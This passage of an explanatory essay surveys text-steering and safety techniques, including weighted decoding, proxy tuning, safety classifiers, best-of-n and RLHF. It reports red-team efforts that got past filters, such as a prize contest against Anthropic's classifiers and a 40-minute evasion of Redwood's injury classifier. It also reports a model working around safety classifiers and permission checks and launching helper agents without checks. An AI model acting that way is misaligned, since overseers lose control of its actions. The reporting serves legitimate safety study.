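In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) tested whether weighted decoding was still useful once users could ask a model for harmless or cheerful text. They compared methods on models with about seven billion parameters, using part of ConGenBench, a collection of tasks they released. For most tests of style, each method produced one continuation for each of 50 openings, and three crowdworkers scored every continuation from 1 to 10 for the desired quality and for fluency. For the plain request, Ashok and Póczos used a single sentence that they had made no effort to refine.

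Mistral Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, scored 7.86 on avoiding toxicity with a plain request, 7.35 with FUDGE, and 7.48 with NeuroLogic, which continues the text from each candidate token and scores the result. Text that Ashok wrote as a human baseline scored 7.92.

Ashok and Póczos report ±0.43 beside these scores, which they define as the average standard deviation over all models and methods. If this figure describes how much single continuations vary, an average over 50 of them is uncertain by only about 0.06, and the gaps of 0.51 and 0.38 are reliable. If it describes how much the averages would vary between repetitions, either gap could be due to chance. So these three scores are not enough to tell which method is better.

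The other tests are more persuasive. Ashok and Póczos compared the methods on toxicity and sentiment with three families of models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), and on news topics, sensationalism and excitement with Mistral Instruct alone. The plain request scored higher than FUDGE and NeuroLogic in all nine cases, though it beat FUDGE on sensationalism by only 0.02. With Falcon and MPT, the request went to the instruction-tuned model while weighted decoding steered the base model, so those results partly measure the benefit of tuning. Still, a developer choosing between the two approaches faces much the same comparison. A plain request also needs no classifier or second model, and the only extra computation is for a few words of prompt.

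Prompting did much worse on structure. Mistral Instruct complied 78 per cent of the time when asked for a continuation of one to ten words, but only 14 per cent of the time when asked for exactly ten, and it never produced exactly one noun on request. People do such tasks almost perfectly. NeuroLogic produced exactly two sentences 100 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for prompting, but it did worse on most word counts and also failed every noun task. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. For style, however, instruction tuning had already made weighted decoding unnecessary at seven billion parameters, so GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts count as displaced for their original purpose.

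### Borrowing a small model's training

The DExperts formula found another use, which was to transfer the effect of fine-tuning from a small model to a large one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived it from the tilted distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at. If π is a fine-tuned model and ρ the model it started from, π is the ideal solution for the reward

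r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Substituting this reward into the formula for the tilted distribution gives back π. Any fine-tuned model therefore implies a reward, even if its developers never used one, and that reward can be applied to another base model:

new probability ∝ ρ_large · (π_small / ρ_small)

Emulated fine-tuning, as Mitchell and colleagues call it, is DExperts with α = 1 applied to a large base model, with a small chat model as the expert and the same small model before fine-tuning as the anti-expert. In their example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model assigns high probability to place names but doesn't single out the correct one. The large base model contains the relevant facts but may answer with a year. Combining the models' predictions gives the right city.

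The method let Mitchell and colleagues vary the size of the base model and the size of the fine-tuned model separately. As judged by GPT-4, a larger base model mainly made answers more accurate, while fine-tuning a larger model mainly made them more helpful. Steering a large base model with a pair of small models achieved nearly 70 per cent of the accuracy gain from replacing the small fine-tuned model with the large one. Each token takes one pass through the large model and two through small ones, which adds little computation when the small models are much smaller than the large one.

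Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tested the same technique on standard benchmarks under the name proxy-tuning. Alisa Liu was also the first author of *DExperts*. They steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion chat model and its base version. On average, this closed 88 per cent of the gap between the large base model and Meta's own 70-billion chat model, but the results varied widely by task. Toxic output fell from 67 per cent to zero, and the steered model did better than Meta's chat model on a test of resistance to common misconceptions. On school arithmetic, its score rose from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, which closed only about half the gap to the chat model's 51.8.

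On programming tasks, the steered models were often no better than the small expert alone. These results suggest that the difference between two small models transfers style and format well but skill less well.

Two models can be combined in this way only if they share a vocabulary, because their logits are added token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. Its experiments steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 using a 1-billion-parameter pair from a different family, OLMo 2. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. This revived the arithmetic of DExperts as a research method, but developers who own a large model need it less because they can fine-tune the model directly.

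Subtracting one model from another can also improve text without any fine-tuning. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared a large model with a small one, for example with 13 billion and 125 million parameters, on the idea that the small model shows bad habits such as repetition more strongly. As *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) sets out the rule, the program picks the token with the highest value of

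log p_large − log p_small

among tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a fraction α of that of its top choice. Suppose the large model gives a repeated word 50 per cent and a fresh one 30 per cent, while the small model gives them 60 and 10. The fresh word wins, because its ratio is 3 and the repeated word's is 0.83. The cut-off is essential. Without it, a nonsensical token with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 per cent would have a ratio of 100 and beat both. In human and automatic evaluations, the method produced better text than top-k or nucleus sampling. Its goal was quality rather than alignment, but it needed the same protection against unlikely tokens as DExperts.

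### Closed interfaces and hard constraints

Weighted decoding needs less access to the model than PPLM, but an outsider still has to see the probabilities, change them, choose a token and have the model continue from it. In 2021 OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. That was enough for Liu and colleagues to apply DExperts to Ada, a version of GPT-3, and cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent.

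In the proxy-tuning experiments, the GPT-3.5 interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also could not continue a partial reply, so Liu and colleagues could control only the first token. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where the answer is a single letter. Proxy-tuning raised accuracy only from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, even though they had trained the small expert model on articles retrieved for those questions. Liu and colleagues asked developers to share output probabilities.

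These limits kept outsiders from steering the strongest models, but they cannot explain why developers, who have full access to their own models' logits, also didn't use these methods to control tone. Prompting is a better explanation for that. Developers did have a reason to reweight tokens when the output had to follow an exact form.

A hard constraint is weighted decoding with a score of 1 for every permitted token and 0 for every other. Yang and Klein describe an earlier poetry system, Hafez, that enforced metre and rhyme this way, and they explain that the method works only when the program can recognize a violation as soon as it occurs. A grammar for computer-readable text meets that condition. In JSON, a common data format, the first character after an opening brace, apart from spaces and line breaks, must be a quotation mark or a closing brace. The program sets the probability of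 every token that would break this rule to zero and draws from the rest. OpenAI added such a feature, Structured Outputs, to its programming interface in 2024. The constraint is applied on OpenAI's servers, so customers can use it without seeing any logits.

Hard constraints also avoid the problem with exponents, since 0 and 1 stay the same at any power. If tokens B and C in the earlier example are permitted and A is not, their probabilities become 75 and 25 per cent, and B remains three times as likely as C. The text can still be wrong or awkward, because a grammar constrains only its form. Hard constraints guarantee that form, which a prompt cannot do, and developers still use them.

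## Classifiers that screen whole messages

Checking each token is enough to enforce a grammar but not to stop insults. In 2020, Facebook researchers barred the chatbot BlenderBot from using any word on a list of offensive words. A classifier flagged 10 per cent of its replies to Reddit conversations before the ban and 9.1 per cent afterwards, because BlenderBot could still be offensive in ordinary words. To catch such replies, a program has to check the whole reply, and often the message before it. Classifiers that do this have outlasted GeDi, FUDGE and the other methods that used a classifier to choose tokens. Developers in 2026 still use them much as the Facebook researchers proposed, so they count as kept.

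### Filter the chatbot or train it

The word-list test comes from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* by Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one that measured GeDi's effect on African-American English. The paper mainly compared a chatbot with a separate filter to a chatbot with safety trained into it.

In the filtered version, a classifier checked both the user's message and BlenderBot's draft reply. If it flagged either one, the program discarded the draft and offered to change the subject to a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087. For the other version, Xu and colleagues ran the classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged a reply or the message before it, they replaced the reply with the same kind of offer. They then trained BlenderBot on the edited conversations and used it without a filter.

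They tested both on 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. Three people judged each reply.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% |
| Safety trained in | 75.6% |
| Same classifier, used as a filter | 87.2% |
| Filter trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% |

The second row used a classifier to train BlenderBot and the third used the same classifier as a filter, so the gap between them shows how much BlenderBot failed to learn from it. For the last row, Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier on about 5,000 more conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The 94.4 per cent is probably a little too high, since the test conversations came from the same collection effort. But the new filter also interfered less in friendly chat, changing the subject in 0.3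 per cent of replies, compared with 2.6 per cent for the old one. People found the filtered chatbot about as engaging as the unfiltered one.

Xu and colleagues recommended the filter but hoped that training would become as effective, because a filter takes extra computation and anyone who downloads an open-source chatbot can leave it out. They also thought a chatbot should eventually understand for itself that what it is saying is unsafe. Developers now train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters as well.

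### Two misses in 2,447

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wanted a filter that practically never failed, for settings where one failure could be a catastrophe. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's practice experiment on fan fiction. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that it did. If the estimate was above about 0.18 per cent, the program discarded the sentence and the model wrote another.

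The low threshold rejects about a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Of 100,033 ordinary continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the final classifier missed two of these. Filtering therefore reduced the share of continuations containing an injury from 2.4 per cent to about 0.003 per cent of those accepted.

Nearly all of this came from the strict threshold. Ziegler and colleagues had put most of their effort into adversarial training, in which contractors write injurious passages that the classifier wrongly accepts and the researchers add those passages to the training data. But the original classifier, before this training, also missed two. Adversarial training did slow deliberate attacks. With a software tool, contractors needed 26 minutes on average to find a passage that fooled the final classifier, up from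 13 for the original. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. A classifier that can be fooled in under an hour still offers little protection against a determined attacker.

Four months later, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the results had fallen "well short" of the target and that the tone of the original announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes writing a description of a gruesome death that the classifier rated as 99.9 per cent likely to be harmless. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style. They didn't regard the project as proof that the approach fails, since they had used a small model and rarely updated it. Many of the misses were also failures of comprehension, which a larger classifier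 would probably reduce.

The experiment shows that a filter can be extremely reliable on ordinary text and still be easy to fool on purpose. It also had an advantage that few products share, because when the filter rejected a sentence, the system only had to write another draft. When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user has a real complaint.

### From a list of rules to a filter

Anthropic ran into this problem with classifiers meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. Participants in a contest with prizes of up to $15,000 spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past the prototype, but no submission got answers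 to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The classifiers learn from synthetic data, which language models write from a list of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. The list names both restricted and permitted subjects. The chemical weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category, and other programs paraphrase and translate them for variety. Sharma and colleagues also add machine-written attacks and a pool of harmless conversations, then fine-tune language models on all of this data. Without the permitted subjects, the classifiers refuse too much, and expanding that part of the list was one of the main changes after the prototype.

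One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer while the model is still writing it, so that users don't have to wait for a finished reply. After each token, this second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the program stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, its training minimizes

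error(y, p₁) + error(y, p₂) + … + error(y, p_T)

where pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, along with a term for ordinary next-token prediction. As in FUDGE, every fragment carries the label of the whole text, but the classifier scores only the token that the model has already picked instead of 200 candidates, which is far less work.

An answer cannot resume once it has been stopped, so the training gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates for successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer ends at the second token. The 0.2 comes too late to change that, so the training treats it as 0.7.

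Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 per cent to under 5. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the computation required rose by 23.7 per cent. They also built classifiers from models of five sizes and found that larger classifiers were consistently harder to fool.

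The 2020 comparison of filtering and training had a similar result. On a sample of prompts from the prize contest, attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with it. Adding the prototype's two classifiers reduced the success rate to 0.5 per cent.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A harmful answer can look harmless when read without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with one that takes the request and the answer together as input. This increased the compute the safeguard needed by half, so they looked for a way to run the classifier less often.

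Their solution was to put a linear probe in front of it. The probe takes the activations h that the guarded model computes anyway, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results up and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe resembles PPLM's one-layer sentiment classifier, but it doesn't change the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

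The probe screens every exchange. If its score, averaged over recent tokens, gets too high, the system passes the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores. A false alarm by the probe uses some extra computation but doesn't refuse anyone, so the probe's threshold can be set low. When Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have been refused.

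The table compares four designs. A serious break is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
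| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly saves computation. Anthropic puts the computation it adds at roughly 1 per cent of what Claude Opus 4 uses. The gain in security is less certain because breaks are so rare. Attackers broke the final design once in 198,000 attempts. If it were no more secure than the first design, we would expect 3.7 breaks in that many attempts, and there would be about a one in nine chance of seeing one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first, which is better evidence of an improvement.

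Anthropic also reports that wrongful refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 per cent. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, they fell by only about a third.

### Why filters kept up with larger models

PPLM needed more compute to steer larger models, but a filter can be much smaller than the model it protects. The best filter for BlenderBot had nearly a quarter of the chatbot's parameters, and by 2026 a probe was enough to screen most traffic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier detects sensitive topics and a slower one examines the flagged messages.

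Filters also leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas training with a reward model changes them. When the filter doesn't trigger, the user gets the model's full capabilities, so the alignment tax consists of refusals and a little computation. Developers can also improve a filter without retraining the model. Xu and colleagues raised their score from 87.2 to 94.4 per cent without changing BlenderBot, and Anthropic can edit its list of rules and generate new data. Probes are a partial exception because each depends on one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe, but training one takes little compute.

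### One model, two products

By 2026 Anthropic was using classifiers to make two products out of what it says is one underlying model: Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. The June 2026 system card describes new classifiers on Fable 5 that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so Fable 5 does only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

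Handing the request to a weaker model clearly improves on BlenderBot's change of subject, because users who are wrongly flagged still get a competent answer. False positives were common. Anthropic said it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, and Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions ended up with Opus.

Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement, and the two models again have identical weights. Researchers who pass a verification program for the life sciences get looser safeguards in that field. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin on cybersecurity, and the classifiers still block some harmless cybersecurity work.

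### Where a filter stops helping

A filter covers only the dangers its developers thought to list. It makes failures on those dangers rare but still possible. Anthropic calls Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". The harmless requests most affected by filters are those that resemble dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

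The filter also protects a model only when the developer runs it. Xu and colleagues' worry about open-source chatbots applies to any model whose weights are downloadable or have been stolen. Anthropic acknowledges in its June card that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

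A filter also does not change what the model behind it is inclined to do. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, together with a few in which the model launched helper agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions.

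## Sampling several answers and keeping the best

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the program returns the highest-rated one. This compares answers with one another, whereas a filter compares each answer with a threshold. PPLM's ranking step was an early example. Researchers first treated best-of-n as a baseline for cleverer methods to beat, since it takes about n times as much computation per answer. It has outlasted many of those methods, largely because developers found a way to generate the samples once instead of for every user.

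### How far n samples can move a model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. They mainly used reinforcement learning against a reward model, which was trained on human comparisons to score summaries. As a "simple alternative", they sampled up to 512 summaries from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and kept the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, needed no further training, whereas reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. They described best-of-n as only mild optimization.

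Rank all the answers a model might give to a prompt by their scores, and let u be the probability that an ordinary answer scores lower than a given one. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of uⁿ is

n · uⁿ⁻¹

and this is how many times more probable best-of-n makes an answer at rank u. With n = 64, the very best answer becomes 64 times as probable, one at the 95th percentile 2.5 times, and one at the 90th percentile only 0.08 times.

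The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of that factor, taken over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = average of [ln n + (n − 1) · ln u]

For the best of n answers, uⁿ is itself equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages −1, so ln u averages −1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The best of n answers outscores a newly sampled answer with probability n/(n + 1).

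| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 5.2 | 99.8% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Each additional nat of divergence from the original model takes about 2.7 times as many samples. The 2019 sentiment experiment had a target of 10 nats, which would take about 60,000 samples per answer. The final 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning reached 14 nats, which would take more than three million samples per answer.

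*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which earlier papers had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, always picking the better one produces a KL divergence from the original model of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n tries, which is usually true of long answers.

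The small distance also gives some protection against scorer errors. Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as probable as it was. If a model writes gibberish once in a million tries, best-of-64 returns gibberish at most 64 times in a million, even if the scorer rates it highest. PPLM had no such limit. Best-of-n also needs only finished text and a score, so it works on models whose logits and activations can't be accessed.

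### A trained checker for school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) applied the idea to a task where answers are right or wrong. Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 school math problems, the GSM8K dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on worked solutions. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each test problem, they generated 100 new solutions and kept the one that the verifier rated highest.

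With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. But by a rough count, writing and checking 100 solutions with the 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the larger model.

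With little training data, the verifiers gave no benefit, probably because they memorized correct answers instead of learning to recognize good reasoning. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the number of sampled answers increased to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, an early case of reward model over-optimization.

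"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. The paper interprets this as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse cues. The result also means that a scorer, like a filter, can use little compute compared with the model whose answers it scores.

### WebGPT against reinforcement learning

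Most questions, unlike those in mathematics, have no answer key. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions from Reddit by searching the web, quoting pages and writing an answer with references. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to human comparisons of answers. At 175 billion parameters, they used the reward model in two ways, to pick the best of 64 sampled answers and to train the model by reinforcement learning. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the answers of the model trained by reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods brought little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

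As in the comparison of PPLM with reinforcement learning, the method that did better had more attempts. Best-of-64 used 64 times as much computation per answer, and Nakano and colleagues found reinforcement learning useful when computation was more limited. They also gave other possible reasons for the result. Best-of-n can try many websites and judge afterward which were useful. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by the imitation model and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on text from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, unlike best-of-n.

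The 68 per cent figure also shows how much selection loses when the scorer is imperfect. By the n/(n + 1) rule, the highest-scoring of 64 answers outscores a fresh answer more than 98 per cent of the time. The gap between the two figures comes partly from noise in human judgment and partly from error in the reward model.

Sampling several answers remained useful with larger models. Nakano and colleagues looked for the best balance between model size and number of samples for a fixed amount of computation per answer. The efficient combinations they chose were 4 samples at 760 million parameters, 16 at 13 billion and 64 at 175 billion. They measured this with a separate reward model instead of human raters, but most early techniques lacked any such comparison across model sizes.

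### Choosing block by block

Best-of-n scores only complete answers, so it can waste hundreds of tokens on an answer that went wrong in the first sentence. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with a value function, which takes an unfinished answer and estimates the average final reward if the original model writes the rest.

They used V in two ways. Token by token, it works like FUDGE, with the predicted reward in place of a classifier's probability:

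new probability ∝ p · exp(λV)

where λ sets the strength. Block by block, the model writes K possible continuations of, say, 32 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the highest V and repeats. With blocks as long as the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-n.

Their first test used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and rewarded replies only for length. Block-by-block selection with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. By the KL formula, each choice among six adds up to 0.96 nats, so three blocks add up to 2.9, the same as best-of-50. Block-by-block selection generates only six answers' worth of text, and it can show the user each block as soon as it is chosen.

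Helpfulness is harder to predict from a partial reply than length is. When a larger PaLM 2 model judged replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control improved little on the other methods. Block-by-block control did substantially better, though shorter blocks generally did worse, and neither method matched ordinary best-of-n. The value function was probably the weak point, since it agreed with human preferences on about 63 per cent of pairs of finished replies, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model.

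Researchers are still refining the idea for models that reason at length. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026), the model judges each of its own steps and either accepts it or writes another. The researchers tested 27 possible next steps by completing each one 16 times. The median step led to success about 94 per cent of the time, and only two steps did so 50 per cent of the time or less. If bad steps are this rare, drawing several candidates at every step is mostly wasteful, and it is better to resample only when a step looks bad.

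### Training on the winners

A developer can put the best answers into a training set instead of showing them to users. The n samples are then generated only once, to build the training set, and the trained model needs only one attempt per question. Developers usually call this rejection sampling, whether they keep the single best answer or every answer that passes a check.

Meta used rejection sampling to train its open-weight chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive rounds of training on human feedback. Up to the fourth, Meta used only rejection sampling, and after that it added reinforcement learning. Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the best of them. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and used a reward model to select the best one.

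Recent reports describe the same step, increasingly with a program or test as the judge. *GLM-5* (2026) used rejection sampling to build training data for logic, coding and agent tasks, before several stages of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning, filtering four attempts per question into about a million examples. In *Marathoner* (2026), a large model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 computer tasks with each of three agent programs. The 40,820 successful attempts, about a quarter of all attempts, became training data for a 9-billion-parameter model.

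Discarding three quarters of such long attempts wastes a lot of computation, and block-by-block selection can help. *WEFT* (2026) divides a task into parts and checks each one. If a part fails, the method restores the state from before that part and retries only that part. Suppose a task has five parts and the model completes each 80 per cent of the time. A whole attempt succeeds only 33 per cent of the time, so one success takes about 15 parts' worth of work if every attempt runs to the end. Retrying only the failed parts takes about six.

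Training on the winning answers can also match values of n that would take too much compute to sample directly. If a model learned to imitate best-of-4 perfectly, drawing four answers from it and keeping the best would be equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model. Eight such rounds would be equivalent to best-of-65,536, which is further from the original model than the 10 nats of the sentiment experiment. In practice, the imitation is imperfect, and errors in the scorer compound over the rounds. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, uses this principle to move the model's whole distribution towards that of best-of-n in repeated steps. It outperformed other methods of training on human feedback in tests on Google's Gemma models.

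### What selection cannot teach

Rejection sampling trains only on successful answers, most of which come from easy questions. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measured this drawback on counting problems by comparing rejection sampling with GRPO, using a 4-billion-parameter base model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers to each prompt and rewards or penalizes each one relative to the group's average. Both methods used the same prompts and the same automatic check.

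On the main set of prompts, GRPO raised accuracy on new problems from 67.3 to 77.8 per cent, while one round of rejection sampling left it at 66.9. With two other sets of prompts, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points. On the set that mixed easy and hard prompts, only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the check came from hard prompts. Three rounds of rejection sampling, sampling from the latest model each time, recovered about 30 per cent of GRPO's lead on the main set. The experiment used only one artificial task and one small model, but Chaudhry tuned rejection sampling over 27 trial runs and did not tune GRPO, so the comparison did not favour GRPO.

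Even GRPO did not increase the number of problems that the model could solve with enough tries. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98 of them at least once, slightly more than the trained models did. Training mostly turned occasional successes into reliable ones. If a model never succeeds, rejection sampling has no correct answers to train it on. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that trained small models by itself and chose rejection sampling as one of its methods. Three rounds improved a 4-billion-parameter model's performance on GSM8K. On a much harder mathematics competition, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved no problems before or after training.

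The benefit may also shrink as models get stronger. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) removed the rejection-sampling stage from a longer training process. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.8 to 37.1 per cent, but a 27-billion-parameter model's fell only from 79.6 to 78.8. The larger model also came from a newer generation and started at 79.0 per cent, so size alone may not explain the difference.

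### Longer answers instead of more answers

Sampling several answers and keeping the best remains a standard option when users are willing to wait or pay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches best-of-16 both for answering questions and for producing training data. Developers publish too little to show how often commercial chatbots use this method for ordinary requests.

Letting the model think for longer within a single answer is now a strong competitor to best-of-n sampling. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three levels of reasoning effort, trained with different length limits and penalties. At the highest level, an added instruction tells the model to write out the alternatives it considers and the hypotheses it rejects. The model then does some of the search within one answer that best-of-n spreads over many, without a separate scorer.

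Best-of-n counts as a technique that survived scaling, because developers still sample several answers, score them and keep the best, much as Stiennon and colleagues did in 2020. Using n times the computation would have been hard to justify for every chatbot message. It is much easier to justify for a training example, which requires the n samples only once and can improve every answer the model gives afterwards.

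## Reinforcement learning from human preferences, from GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Best-of-n needs extra samples for every answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same kind of scorer to train the model, so its first answer is closer to what people prefer. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 in 2019, they called the results mixed. Three years later, OpenAI used largely the same method to build InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3.

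### Learning a reward from choices

For their first task, Ziegler and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books in a cheerful way. They gave the 774-million-parameter version some further training on books, then took three steps:

1. The model wrote four short continuations of the same excerpt, and a paid labeler picked the most positive and happy one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give any continuation a score.
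3. A training algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its continuations scored higher.

Labelers at first rated the model's writing from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the writing changed.

The reward model is a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produces a single number, r, instead of logits. If the labeler picks continuation b, training minimizes

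loss = −log [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)) ]

This is the softmax formula with scores in place of logits. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give a 61 per cent probability that the labeler will pick the first continuation. If the labeler picks it, the loss is 0.49, compared with 1.39 for a reward model that scores all four equally.

In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the language model writes a batch of continuations (1,024 in this case), the reward model scores them, and an extra output of the language model estimates what score to expect. PPO then makes a continuation's tokens more probable if it scored above the estimate and less probable if it scored below. PPO also discourages large changes in response to any one batch, since a large change based on a few samples can ruin a model. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million continuations, or 400 for every human choice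 in a run with 5,000 choices.

On 1,024 new excerpts, with three labelers voting on each, people preferred the continuations from the model tuned on those 5,000 choices to the original model's 88 per cent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 86 per cent). A model tuned for vivid description won 86 per cent of the time. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made little difference on either task, probably because GPT-2 could already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text and needed only a few examples to connect that distinction to the reward.

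### What the KL penalty prevents

PPO does not maximize the reward model's score alone. If π is the model in training and ρ the original, the full reward for a response y to a prompt x is

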